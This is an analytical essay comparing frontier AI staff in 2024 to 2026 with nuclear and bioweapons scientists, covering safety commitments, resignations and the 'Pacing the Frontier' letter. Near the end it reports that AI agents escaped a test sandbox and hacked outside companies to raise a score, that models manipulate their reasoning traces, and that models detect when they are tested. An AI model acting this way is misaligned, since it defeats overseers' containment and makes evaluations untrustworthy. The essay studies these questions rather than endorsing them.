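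The evidence for these claims is uneven. Ellen's example of managers reassigning safety staff at DeepMind was a thirdhand report that he said he could not confirm. The claim that safety research helps to build more capable AI has better support. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic described solving safety problems as "a way to unlock further scaling." Under such a policy, solving a safety problem lets the company train a more powerful model sooner, which is harmful if the solution only appears to work.

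A commenter answered Ellen with the employee's replacement argument, that if a safety-minded person turns the job down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it. The company will then look just as responsible, but fewer people inside it will be saying that the work could kill everyone. The commenter applied this argument even to jobs making AI more capable. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that lists such jobs, also defended them as the best step for some people.

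Ellen replied that people should not treat working at these companies as a purely individual decision. If the whole AI safety community refused and said why, the public would learn more than it would from one person quietly refusing. The physicists who refused missile defense money had reasoned the same way about lending the program their prestige. Ellen said he would rather see less talented, sketchy-looking people join the AI companies instead.

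How replaceable the staff are is partly a factual question, and the OpenAI emails offer some evidence. Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind." Sutskever thought that powerful ideas came from top people and that computing clusters mattered less. Brockman worried over individual candidates by name. These emails suggest that the company did not expect to find an equally good substitute for each researcher. A brilliant researcher who makes AI more capable therefore can't easily say that refusing to do the work would change nothing. For a brilliant safety researcher, being hard to replace is a reason to join, unless Ellen is right that the work itself does harm.

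### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI existed to ensure that somebody responsible built AGI first, it should have been content for another responsible group to do so. A typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

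This clause was an unusually generous leaving condition for a whole company. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI cited it as part of how the company had tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome.

The weakness was that OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, whether it was close and whether it was ahead, and a company in a race has reasons to answer no each time. The people who could overrule OpenAI's managers are not very separate from the company either. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page run by critics of the company, nine of the 11 directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who joined in September 2026.

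OpenAI has not stepped aside for anyone, but that does not prove it broke its promise, because it could reasonably say that no project had met the conditions. In April 2026 it published new principles, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that they leave out stepping aside. OpenAI's *Our principles* does mention dealing with some problems before going further, and says the company must be prepared to update its positions. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. By then, though, Anthropic was a strong competitor with a reputation for caution, which is roughly the situation the clause was written for. The promise had required little of OpenAI in 2018, and the company stopped repeating it at about the time it might have had to give up a lot to keep it.

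Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. A mission statement is weak evidence of conduct, but people who still saw safety as the company's reason for existing would probably have kept the word.

In September 2026, however, Altman said that the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nine days later he also told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, and asked for global standards. Taken literally, that rules out the replacement argument, which accepts some risk from one's own work because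 the risk from a rival's would be worse. But he may have meant it as a goal for regulators, and Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports him saying that pacing does not mean stopping. Delaying a valuable model while rivals go ahead would be good evidence that concern for safety controls what OpenAI does, and much stronger evidence than the speech.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

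Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releasing new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level. It also promised to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, to set the tests to trigger early, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

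In a footnote to that document, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed for loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. It therefore rejected the replacement argument for ordinary competition and kept it for a threat comparable to Hitler. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its policy unilaterally and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

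After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the core promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But that version, from May 2025, stopped requiring that models at the third safety level be protected from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That may be right, but the timing was convenient for Anthropic, which activated the third level's safeguards that same month.

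In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise. The latest version found, from July 2026, compares with the first like this:

| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever its models outrun its safety measures | When it clearly leads with a "highly capable" model and cannot show the risk is contained, or when all such competitors can show this and it falls short of them |
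| If rivals are less careful | Their dangerous models do not excuse its own | It cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone |
| When the duty to delay lapses | Possible loosening in an extreme emergency | In the first case, when it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Otherwise | Plans its finances for a pause | Would "strongly consider" pausing |

"Highly capable" means, roughly, that AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

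Anthropic publicly gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the security Anthropic had envisioned for later safety levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

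People disagree about whether this broke a promise. An Anthropic employee, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 version did let the board amend the policy, but its exception for rivals was much narrower than the employee describes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. If other companies reason that way, Anthropic's influence on them, which helped to justify its existence, now discourages commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its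 existing protections.

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was a weak control on its work. The company had said what would make it stop, but it changed that condition when it could no longer show that its models were below the danger threshold. Some of its reasons for the change were new information, such as ambiguous test results and slow government action, but it already knew about less careful competitors when it made the promise.

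Anthropic says the promise nonetheless led it to build stronger safeguards, and Carlsmith notes that the company had earlier taken costly steps to avoid advancing the frontier. The new policy also fits the replacement argument better than the old one did. That argument justifies building dangerous AI only while a worse developer would otherwise lead, and Anthropic now promises to delay when there is no such developer.

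Anthropic may never have to pause development. It would first need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and competitors keep their best work secret. Its promise to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor with such a model is careful, so one reckless company would release Anthropic from it. If every company adopted the same terms, each could keep building while it waited for the others.

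## Frontier AI staff, 2024 to 2026: what they say and what they do

Anthropic's current rules require it to delay only when its competitors are behind or also being careful. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of Anthropic and its competitors asked the US government to help change that.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28 they published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They also wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

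The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that the signers wanted the option to slow down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone could sign the letter and still train a larger model without contradicting it.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 by August 2. The signers included Dario Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

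In 1945 Groves held on to Szilard's petition until it was too late to matter. Most of the 2026 signers were agreeing with their bosses, which takes less courage and is weaker evidence of conviction. But 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, so some of them probably thought signing was risky.

The number of signatures varied widely by company. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the first day's list, which has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic supplied nearly half the names, though Google and Meta are far larger. Recruiters and salespeople signed as well as safety researchers, and so did several people at OpenAI who gave their job as pretraining. People who did not sign may have disagreed, thought the letter too weak, or just not got around to it. Meta's leaders were split. On the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg,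 the chief executive, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom."

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If AI researchers, like the students whom Abdalla and colleagues surveyed, underestimate how many of their peers share their concerns, a list of a thousand names would correct the mistake.

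### Jacob Coxon and earlier departures

Coxon also signed the letter, and he resigned six weeks later. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports how he compared his two employers. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

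He knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* says he had been at Anthropic for four months, while *I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the blogger paddo (2026), cites a report that he joined only in July. But several Anthropic employees confirmed what he said about their company. His description of OpenAI is harder to check. It can't fit everyone there, because Pachocki responded to the resignation by calling for "extreme caution" and two of OpenAI's safety staff said the companies should slow down.

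Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by quitting before the first of them vested, according to paddo. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he told readers he was leaving the industry altogether. Skeptics pointed out that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. The timing shows he planned the publicity, as most people with a message do. He wanted other researchers to act too, and asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions."

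Earlier departures drew much less attention. In May 2024 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left the company, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that April after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. The same month Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, a serious concern but one mostly unrelated to the risk of mass death.

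By paddo's count, Leike's post reached 6 million views, Sharma's about 1 million and Coxon's 169 million within five days. He attributes the difference to the replies, where this time current senior staff at the company publicly agreed.

Leike now works at Anthropic and signed the letter as an employee there. His objection was evidently to how OpenAI was building AI, and another frontier company could satisfy it. Coxon's objection covered both companies, so he had nowhere in the industry to go. Counting both men as people who quit over safety hides this difference. A company can lose every employee like Leike to a more careful competitor without the industry losing anyone.

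### Hubinger and Marks stay

Hubinger leads the research at Anthropic that is supposed to produce a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply to Coxon was blunter than most resignation letters. He gave his estimate of more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to find such a plan.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote a longer explanation in a personal capacity. He said companies continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible rivals would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Few people who still work at such a company name commercial incentives first. If he is right, the replacement argument is only part of why companies continue, and commercial incentives would probably keep much of the work going even if every rival became careful.

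He gave another reason for his own involvement, which was that he hoped his safety research would make extinction less likely. The research could do that whether or not Anthropic should exist. He does not say in his post what would persuade him that the research was failing, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether his reason is a justification or a rationalization. He did describe the current plan, "insofar as there is a plan," as making AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

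According to Nolan, Pachocki has made a similar case that making future AI safe will take more powerful AI. This may well be correct, because AI already does much of the research at these companies. But relying on this argument is dangerous, because every gap in safety becomes a reason to build a stronger model. Anyone who relies on it needs a stopping rule, such as a minimum score on alignment tests that each model must reach before it helps to train the next. Still, Pachocki called racing toward self-improving AI risky and said he favored both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow down.

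Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees may see more alarming evidence, or they may face less risk in speaking. Selection could also explain the pattern, because senior people at Anthropic tend to have joined early, when the company was small and attracted mostly people who were already worried. Someone who joined in 2026 may have come for the salary or because the company was succeeding.

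### What researchers say off the record

The journalist Jasmine Sun spent months going to the AI industry's parties and conferences. She also held hour-long, off-the-record interviews with researchers from frontier companies, some of them friends and others strangers, about their broad views on AI. She described what she learned to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi on June 4, 2026, before the letter and Coxon's resignation.

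Sun asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old getting Bs at school. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, had no idea. They said it was a scary time and there might not be many jobs left. Nobody could quote them, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

She heard several motives for continuing. Some researchers were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity. Others thought the technology was coming whatever anyone did. This is only half of the replacement argument, since it explains why refusing would be pointless but not why taking part is right. Still others wanted to secure their own future before AI created a "permanent underclass." That motive probably does drive what people do, but it offers nothing to those who end up in the underclass, and researchers are unlikely to state it in an open letter.

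A small minority either didn't care whether humans stay in charge or preferred that AIs take over, views that Sun calls "successionist-lite." One man told her that his worry about the future was "what if the monkeys [humans] are still running the show?" Another influential person said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what happened to humans next year. Sun doesn't think such views are common in the companies. But arguments about whether a company makes AI safer won't persuade someone who doesn't mind if humans lose control.

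She also found that "doomer" was the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. It suggested a pessimist who would have opposed the Industrial Revolution. People admired the founders of disruptive companies such as Mechanize, a startup that says it wants to automate all human labor. Sun thinks these attitudes matter mainly because talent is so scarce. If caution looks like weakness, impressionable young researchers will choose to make AI more capable instead of safer. Technical safety research has suffered less from the stigma, she says, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of AI's dangers.

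Sun's work is the closest equivalent to Gusterson's fieldwork for frontier AI staff, but it is much thinner. She gave no numbers and has not published the conversations, and nobody can check whether her friends resemble their colleagues. Some of the most striking remarks came from casual talk at workshops and on walks, with people who did not necessarily work at frontier companies.

### An interview study of the wider profession

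Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, describe their methods much more fully, but they studied different people. They conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and interviewed 13 people in both years. They found participants by searching LinkedIn for people who had signed up for online AI events. Half lived in the United States, and most were managers, data scientists, researchers or software engineers at ordinary companies. One worked at a leading AI laboratory. The researchers say they did not aim for a representative sample.

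These professionals largely agreed that AI was already affecting society, but they had trouble saying who was responsible. A salesman of customer service tools described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits," with nobody accountable for the whole. Most often, participants blamed the data. When they saw a conflict between two goals, such as accuracy and fairness, they consistently said somebody else should resolve it. A man in a senior AI policy job saw his role as telling others which choices they would have to make. Another participant said he stopped listening when anyone used a word like "catastrophic."

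Most of this fits what Bandura called displacement or diffusion of responsibility. But one developer said his colleagues couldn't just blame the data, and another participant blocked a government contract to automate scholarship decisions, even though his own company would have done the work.

Comparing these people with Hubinger and Marks doesn't show that frontier staff are more honest about responsibility. The interviews took place at least three years before Hubinger and Marks spoke, and Anthis and colleagues asked a broad group of people about AI in general, whereas Hubinger and Marks volunteered. A random sample of engineers at OpenAI or Google might sound much more like the LinkedIn group.

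### Estimates of extinction risk

Surveys of AI researchers partly avoid the problem of volunteers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical researcher answered 10 percent. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the typical answers were again 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

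Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers gave them before AI agents were breaking into companies or writing most of a laboratory's code, and may well have changed their minds since. But most of the researchers had published at academic conferences, and many had never worked at a frontier company, so the surveys do show that estimates like Hubinger's were not confined to a few companies with products to sell.

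Prominent people have given higher figures. Axios lists Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, Musk at up to 20 percent, and Amodei at 25 percent for things going "really, really badly," which need not mean extinction. Averaging these figures wouldn't show what the staff think, because they come from famous people whom journalists often ask.

Axios also points out that researchers may use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often one would kill everyone. But the estimate still isn't reassuring, because people who really can't tell whether a technology is safe should find out before they go ahead with it.

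### Training paused and training begun

On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to get a better score. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Accounts differ on what the companies then paused. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, and Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause it.

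They did not stop for long. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28, a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him." The day before, on September 12, he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet. But he said pacing "does not mean halting model training." He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and asked governments to help coordinate the rest.

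In a second essay at the end of November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some evaluations, and OpenAI pauses training, according to Altman |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a model significantly more powerful than Astra |
| September 12 | Anthropic commits to admitting outside evaluators |
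| November | Anthropic postpones its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, until January |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a trial 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve later models |

The six-week delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

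The delay is a real sacrifice but a short one, and Amodei had written in September that an *extra year or two* could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that even a year or two is too little, because getting the risk very low would take many years. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China.

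### Alarm, marketing or a race nobody can leave

Many people took Hubinger's post for advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and warning that a product might end the world makes the product sound powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, though someone marketing the product would have denied it too.

Concern about safety helps Anthropic recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Warnings can also attract people to the work they are meant to discourage. Anthis and colleagues note that Altman has said Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and fiercest critics of building superintelligence, played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

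But the marketing theory doesn't explain Sun's interviews well, because off-the-record remarks are a poor way to advertise. It also doesn't fit what happened after Hubinger's post. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and even Ted Cruz, who had been one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China, said guardrails were needed. Axios described the companies as in "full panic" about losing control of the politics. Anthropic also announced its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, too late to raise the price of the offering.

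Whether the staff mean their warnings is a separate question from whether the companies should continue. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, accepts that the staff are sincere. But he doubts that current methods can produce superintelligence, and blames a quasi-religious belief that it will save or destroy the world. He thinks the danger comes from agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools, and that the companies could stop developing them while losing almost no revenue. He may be right about agents equipped for hacking, but giving up powerful, persistent agents altogether would hurt the companies much more. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, so such agents are central to how it works.

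The signatories say that nobody can slow down alone without falling behind. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered, "It is their company. They could just stop." He has a point about the chief executives who signed, though not about an engineer who controls one part of one model. Anthropic's delay supports him a little, since it shows that a leading company can delay for at least six weeks without a law requiring it. The replacement argument depends on how much longer a company could delay before a less careful rival took over, and six weeks is too short to show that.

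Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. That may well be true of a company that mainly wants customers. It would be tempted to cheat even if all its rivals slowed down, so any agreement would need penalties. But someone who fears that the race will kill everyone would rather slow down together than win. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, and it is easier to solve because each player only needs to be confident that the others will stop too. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, which is what a player in an assurance game would say. Marks's mixture of commercial incentives and fear suggests that the companies are playing both games at once.

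Asking for outside restraint can therefore be sincere. It can also be comfortable, because a person who will stop only when everyone else does may never have to stop. Some critics suspect a worse motive, that the leading companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The letter gives that theory little support, since its signers asked for tools to slow the leading companies.

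Most of the people who have spoken publicly work or used to work at Anthropic, and several of the most prominent work on safety. Their candor is good evidence about them, but it reveals little about the engineers at Google and Meta who have said nothing, or about the Chinese companies whose progress others cite as a reason to continue.

Amodei's record provides more evidence than most people's because he has published his reasons over several years. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to use the time to learn much about alignment. Once he thought that had changed, he began calling for a slowdown, as one would expect if that had been his real reason. In November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable," but added that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

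This is a very weak condition for leaving, because he doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, and Hubinger's admission that it has no plan evidently didn't change it. The training delay is much easier to check. Anthropic postponed the run until January to improve its security and alignment. If the company starts training in January with that work unfinished, it will not have acted on its stated reason for waiting.

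## What the cases share, and what they predict about AI staff

Anthropic's January training run will test one company's stated reason for waiting. The older cases allow a wider comparison because people stopped in some of them. In the table below, "strong" means people showed clear signs of the mechanism, "weak" means there were a few signs or signs in only part of the group, and "absent" means there are none on record. The last three groups in the table paused or refused.

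| Case | Divided knowledge | Moral questions set aside | Replacement argument | Professional identity | Responsibility passed to others | High cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos physicists | weak | strong | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| Livermore designers | weak | weak | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Nuclear strategists | absent | strong | weak | strong | weak | weak |
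| Soviet hydrogen bomb physicists | weak | weak | strong | weak | strong | strong |
| Soviet biological weapons scientists | strong | strong | strong | weak | weak | strong |
| Frontier AI staff | absent | weak | strong | weak | strong | strong |
| Geneticists, 1974 | absent | absent | absent | strong | absent | weak |
| Influenza researchers, 2012 | absent | absent | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Physicists who refused SDI money | weak | absent | strong | weak | absent | weak |

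People rarely needed to be ignorant of what they were making to keep working. Knowledge was strongly divided only in the Soviet biological weapons program, and even there the scientists knew they were making weapons. The geneticists had a strong professional identity and still stopped, so professional identity seems to hold people to whatever their occupation admires, which can include caution. The physicists who refused SDI money did so knowing that somebody else would take it.

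All six groups that carried on set moral questions aside, and the three that stopped did not, but this is nearly circular, since people who stop over a moral question haven't set it aside. What people stood to lose by stopping is more informative because an observer can estimate it before they decide. Four of the six groups that carried on had a lot to lose, while all three that stopped had little. The two exceptions are the nuclear strategists, who already moved between universities, think tanks and government, and the Los Alamos physicists. Rotblat went home to a university job, and other physicists could probably have done the same, but nearly all of them stayed.

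Nine cases can't prove much, especially since historians chose them for being dramatic. Some of the "absent" marks may also mean only that nobody checked. Gusterson lived among weapons scientists for two years, but nobody did that with the influenza researchers.

### Six predictions

The weapons studies suggest six things about AI staff.

| Prediction | Where it comes from | Verdict for AI staff |
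|---|---|---|
| Reasons outlast their premises | Los Alamos after Germany's defeat | Untested |
| Departures are few, late and individual | Rotblat, Woodruff, Alibek | Mostly borne out |
| People take passing technical tests for control | Gusterson on the Nevada tests | Contradicted by those who have spoken |
| Outside criticism strengthens identity | Brown on the protesters at Livermore | Untested |
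| Expert language screens out moral questions | Cohn on nuclear strategists | Partly borne out |
| Staff deny that the harm will happen | Livermore's designers | Contradicted by those who have spoken |

The main reason AI staff give for continuing is that a worse developer would otherwise lead. Nobody knows what they would do if that stopped being true, because it hasn't yet. One warning sign comes from Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Soviet officers exaggerated the American biological threat to similar effect.

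Pachocki (2026), at OpenAI, gives a different reason in *An Alien Mind*. He says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI. This may be true, but like his argument that safety research needs stronger models, it gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous, even when OpenAI's own work has made it so. It is hard to think of a discovery that would defeat it. Pachocki seems aware of the problem, since he warns that the need for defenses must not become an excuse for recklessness.

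The weapons studies have predicted departures well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier companies since 2023. The list starts with Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and includes the July letter, whose signers mostly kept their jobs. Axios points out that earlier resigners had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. Coxon left before receiving his, but he too had been in the industry for years.

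Lists like this miss people who leave quietly. In 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Anthropic's founders are one large exception to the pattern of individual departures, because they left OpenAI as a group and then built a competitor. No group of Livermore designers could have left to start a rival weapons laboratory.

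Gusterson thought a successful nuclear test reassured designers about much more than the bomb. Pachocki describes a success that had nearly the opposite effect. In mid-2023 an OpenAI project produced the first results that convinced him reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, would keep improving with more training. He and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves. He wrote this three years later, in an essay calling for caution, so he may have remembered the night as more solemn than it was.

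OpenAI mainly checks its reasoning models by reading what they write as they reason. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Coxon said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Nuclear designers never had this problem, because a bomb cannot detect a test and change its behavior.

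Pachocki and Coxon both worked on building models, so these doubts are not confined to safety teams. But an engineer whose forecasts of a model's performance keep coming true may feel much as Gusterson's designers did, though no one has published a study of whether this happens.

Brown said that protesters at the gates strengthened his convictions. AI staff have critics too, but where protesters told Livermore's designers that their work was wrong, many skeptics tell AI staff that they don't believe their own warnings. The natural answer is to repeat the warning more forcefully. Hubinger's post reads a bit like that when he insists that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. Criticism may therefore strengthen staff members' sense of themselves as people who take the danger seriously, which they can keep up for years without leaving, though this is a guess.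 Lichtenberg reports that another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," but Coxon had been a colleague until that week, so Benton's agreement is little evidence of how staff react to outsiders.

The evidence on language is mixed. AI staff describe the harm plainly. Writing alongside the July letter, for example, Swante Scholz of Google expressed worry that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. The strategists Cohn described would have had trouble saying that in their professional vocabulary.

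AI staff are vaguer about the remedy. The letter's signers asked for tools to "pace" the frontier. In the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant directing more research and development toward safety, not doing less of it. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but said that pacing needed a much clearer definition. So "pace" can mean "stop," "slow down" or "carry on and do more safety research." The term helped more than a thousand people agree, partly because they could sign without saying how much they would give up.

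### Does candor restrain people or help them continue?

Livermore's designers could believe that nobody would use their bombs, because the bombs were supposed to sit unused. To deny the danger of their own work, AI staff would have to say that AI will never be very powerful, even though their job is to make it powerful.

The staff who have spoken vary in how worried they are. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed the July letter although he did not yet think the pace of development was dangerous, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good. Staff who have said nothing may deny the danger or never think about it. But people like Hubinger and Pachocki clearly do not show the denial that Lifton and others expected from weapons scientists.

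Researchers may admit that their work is dangerous and still continue it. Sakharov calculated the number of victims of nuclear tests in 1957, and four years later he directed work on the largest bomb ever exploded. His concern about those victims also led him to threaten to resign in 1962 and then to promote the test ban, but that was about five years after he had acknowledged the danger. A similar delay would be rather long for AI staff who expect AI to improve itself within the next few years.

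Admitting the danger may even make it easier to continue. A critic who persuades a weapons designer that deterrence could fail might change his mind. But the critic has little to tell an AI researcher who already says the work might kill everyone and has stayed in the job anyway. Colleagues may also admire the researcher's honesty.

Pachocki's essay shows how hard it is to tell which is happening. He published it on September 6, 2026, nine days after OpenAI began training its much more powerful new model. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also wrote that OpenAI was steering its research toward AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, though he said this didn't make acceleration the right choice for researchers collectively. But he said OpenAI would hold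 back further scaling on its own when necessary, and he asked for safety standards that outside auditors or governments could enforce.

Lobbying is a useful test of a company's warnings because it concerns rules that would bind the company. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI could dislike one bill and still want audits, but if it opposes every audit bill that has a chance of passing, its chief scientist's candor is doing little to restrain it.

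People who left Anthropic give conflicting evidence about the company. Mrinank Sharma wrote in his resignation letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions," but he did not say which actions. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that competitive pressure would make it do so later.

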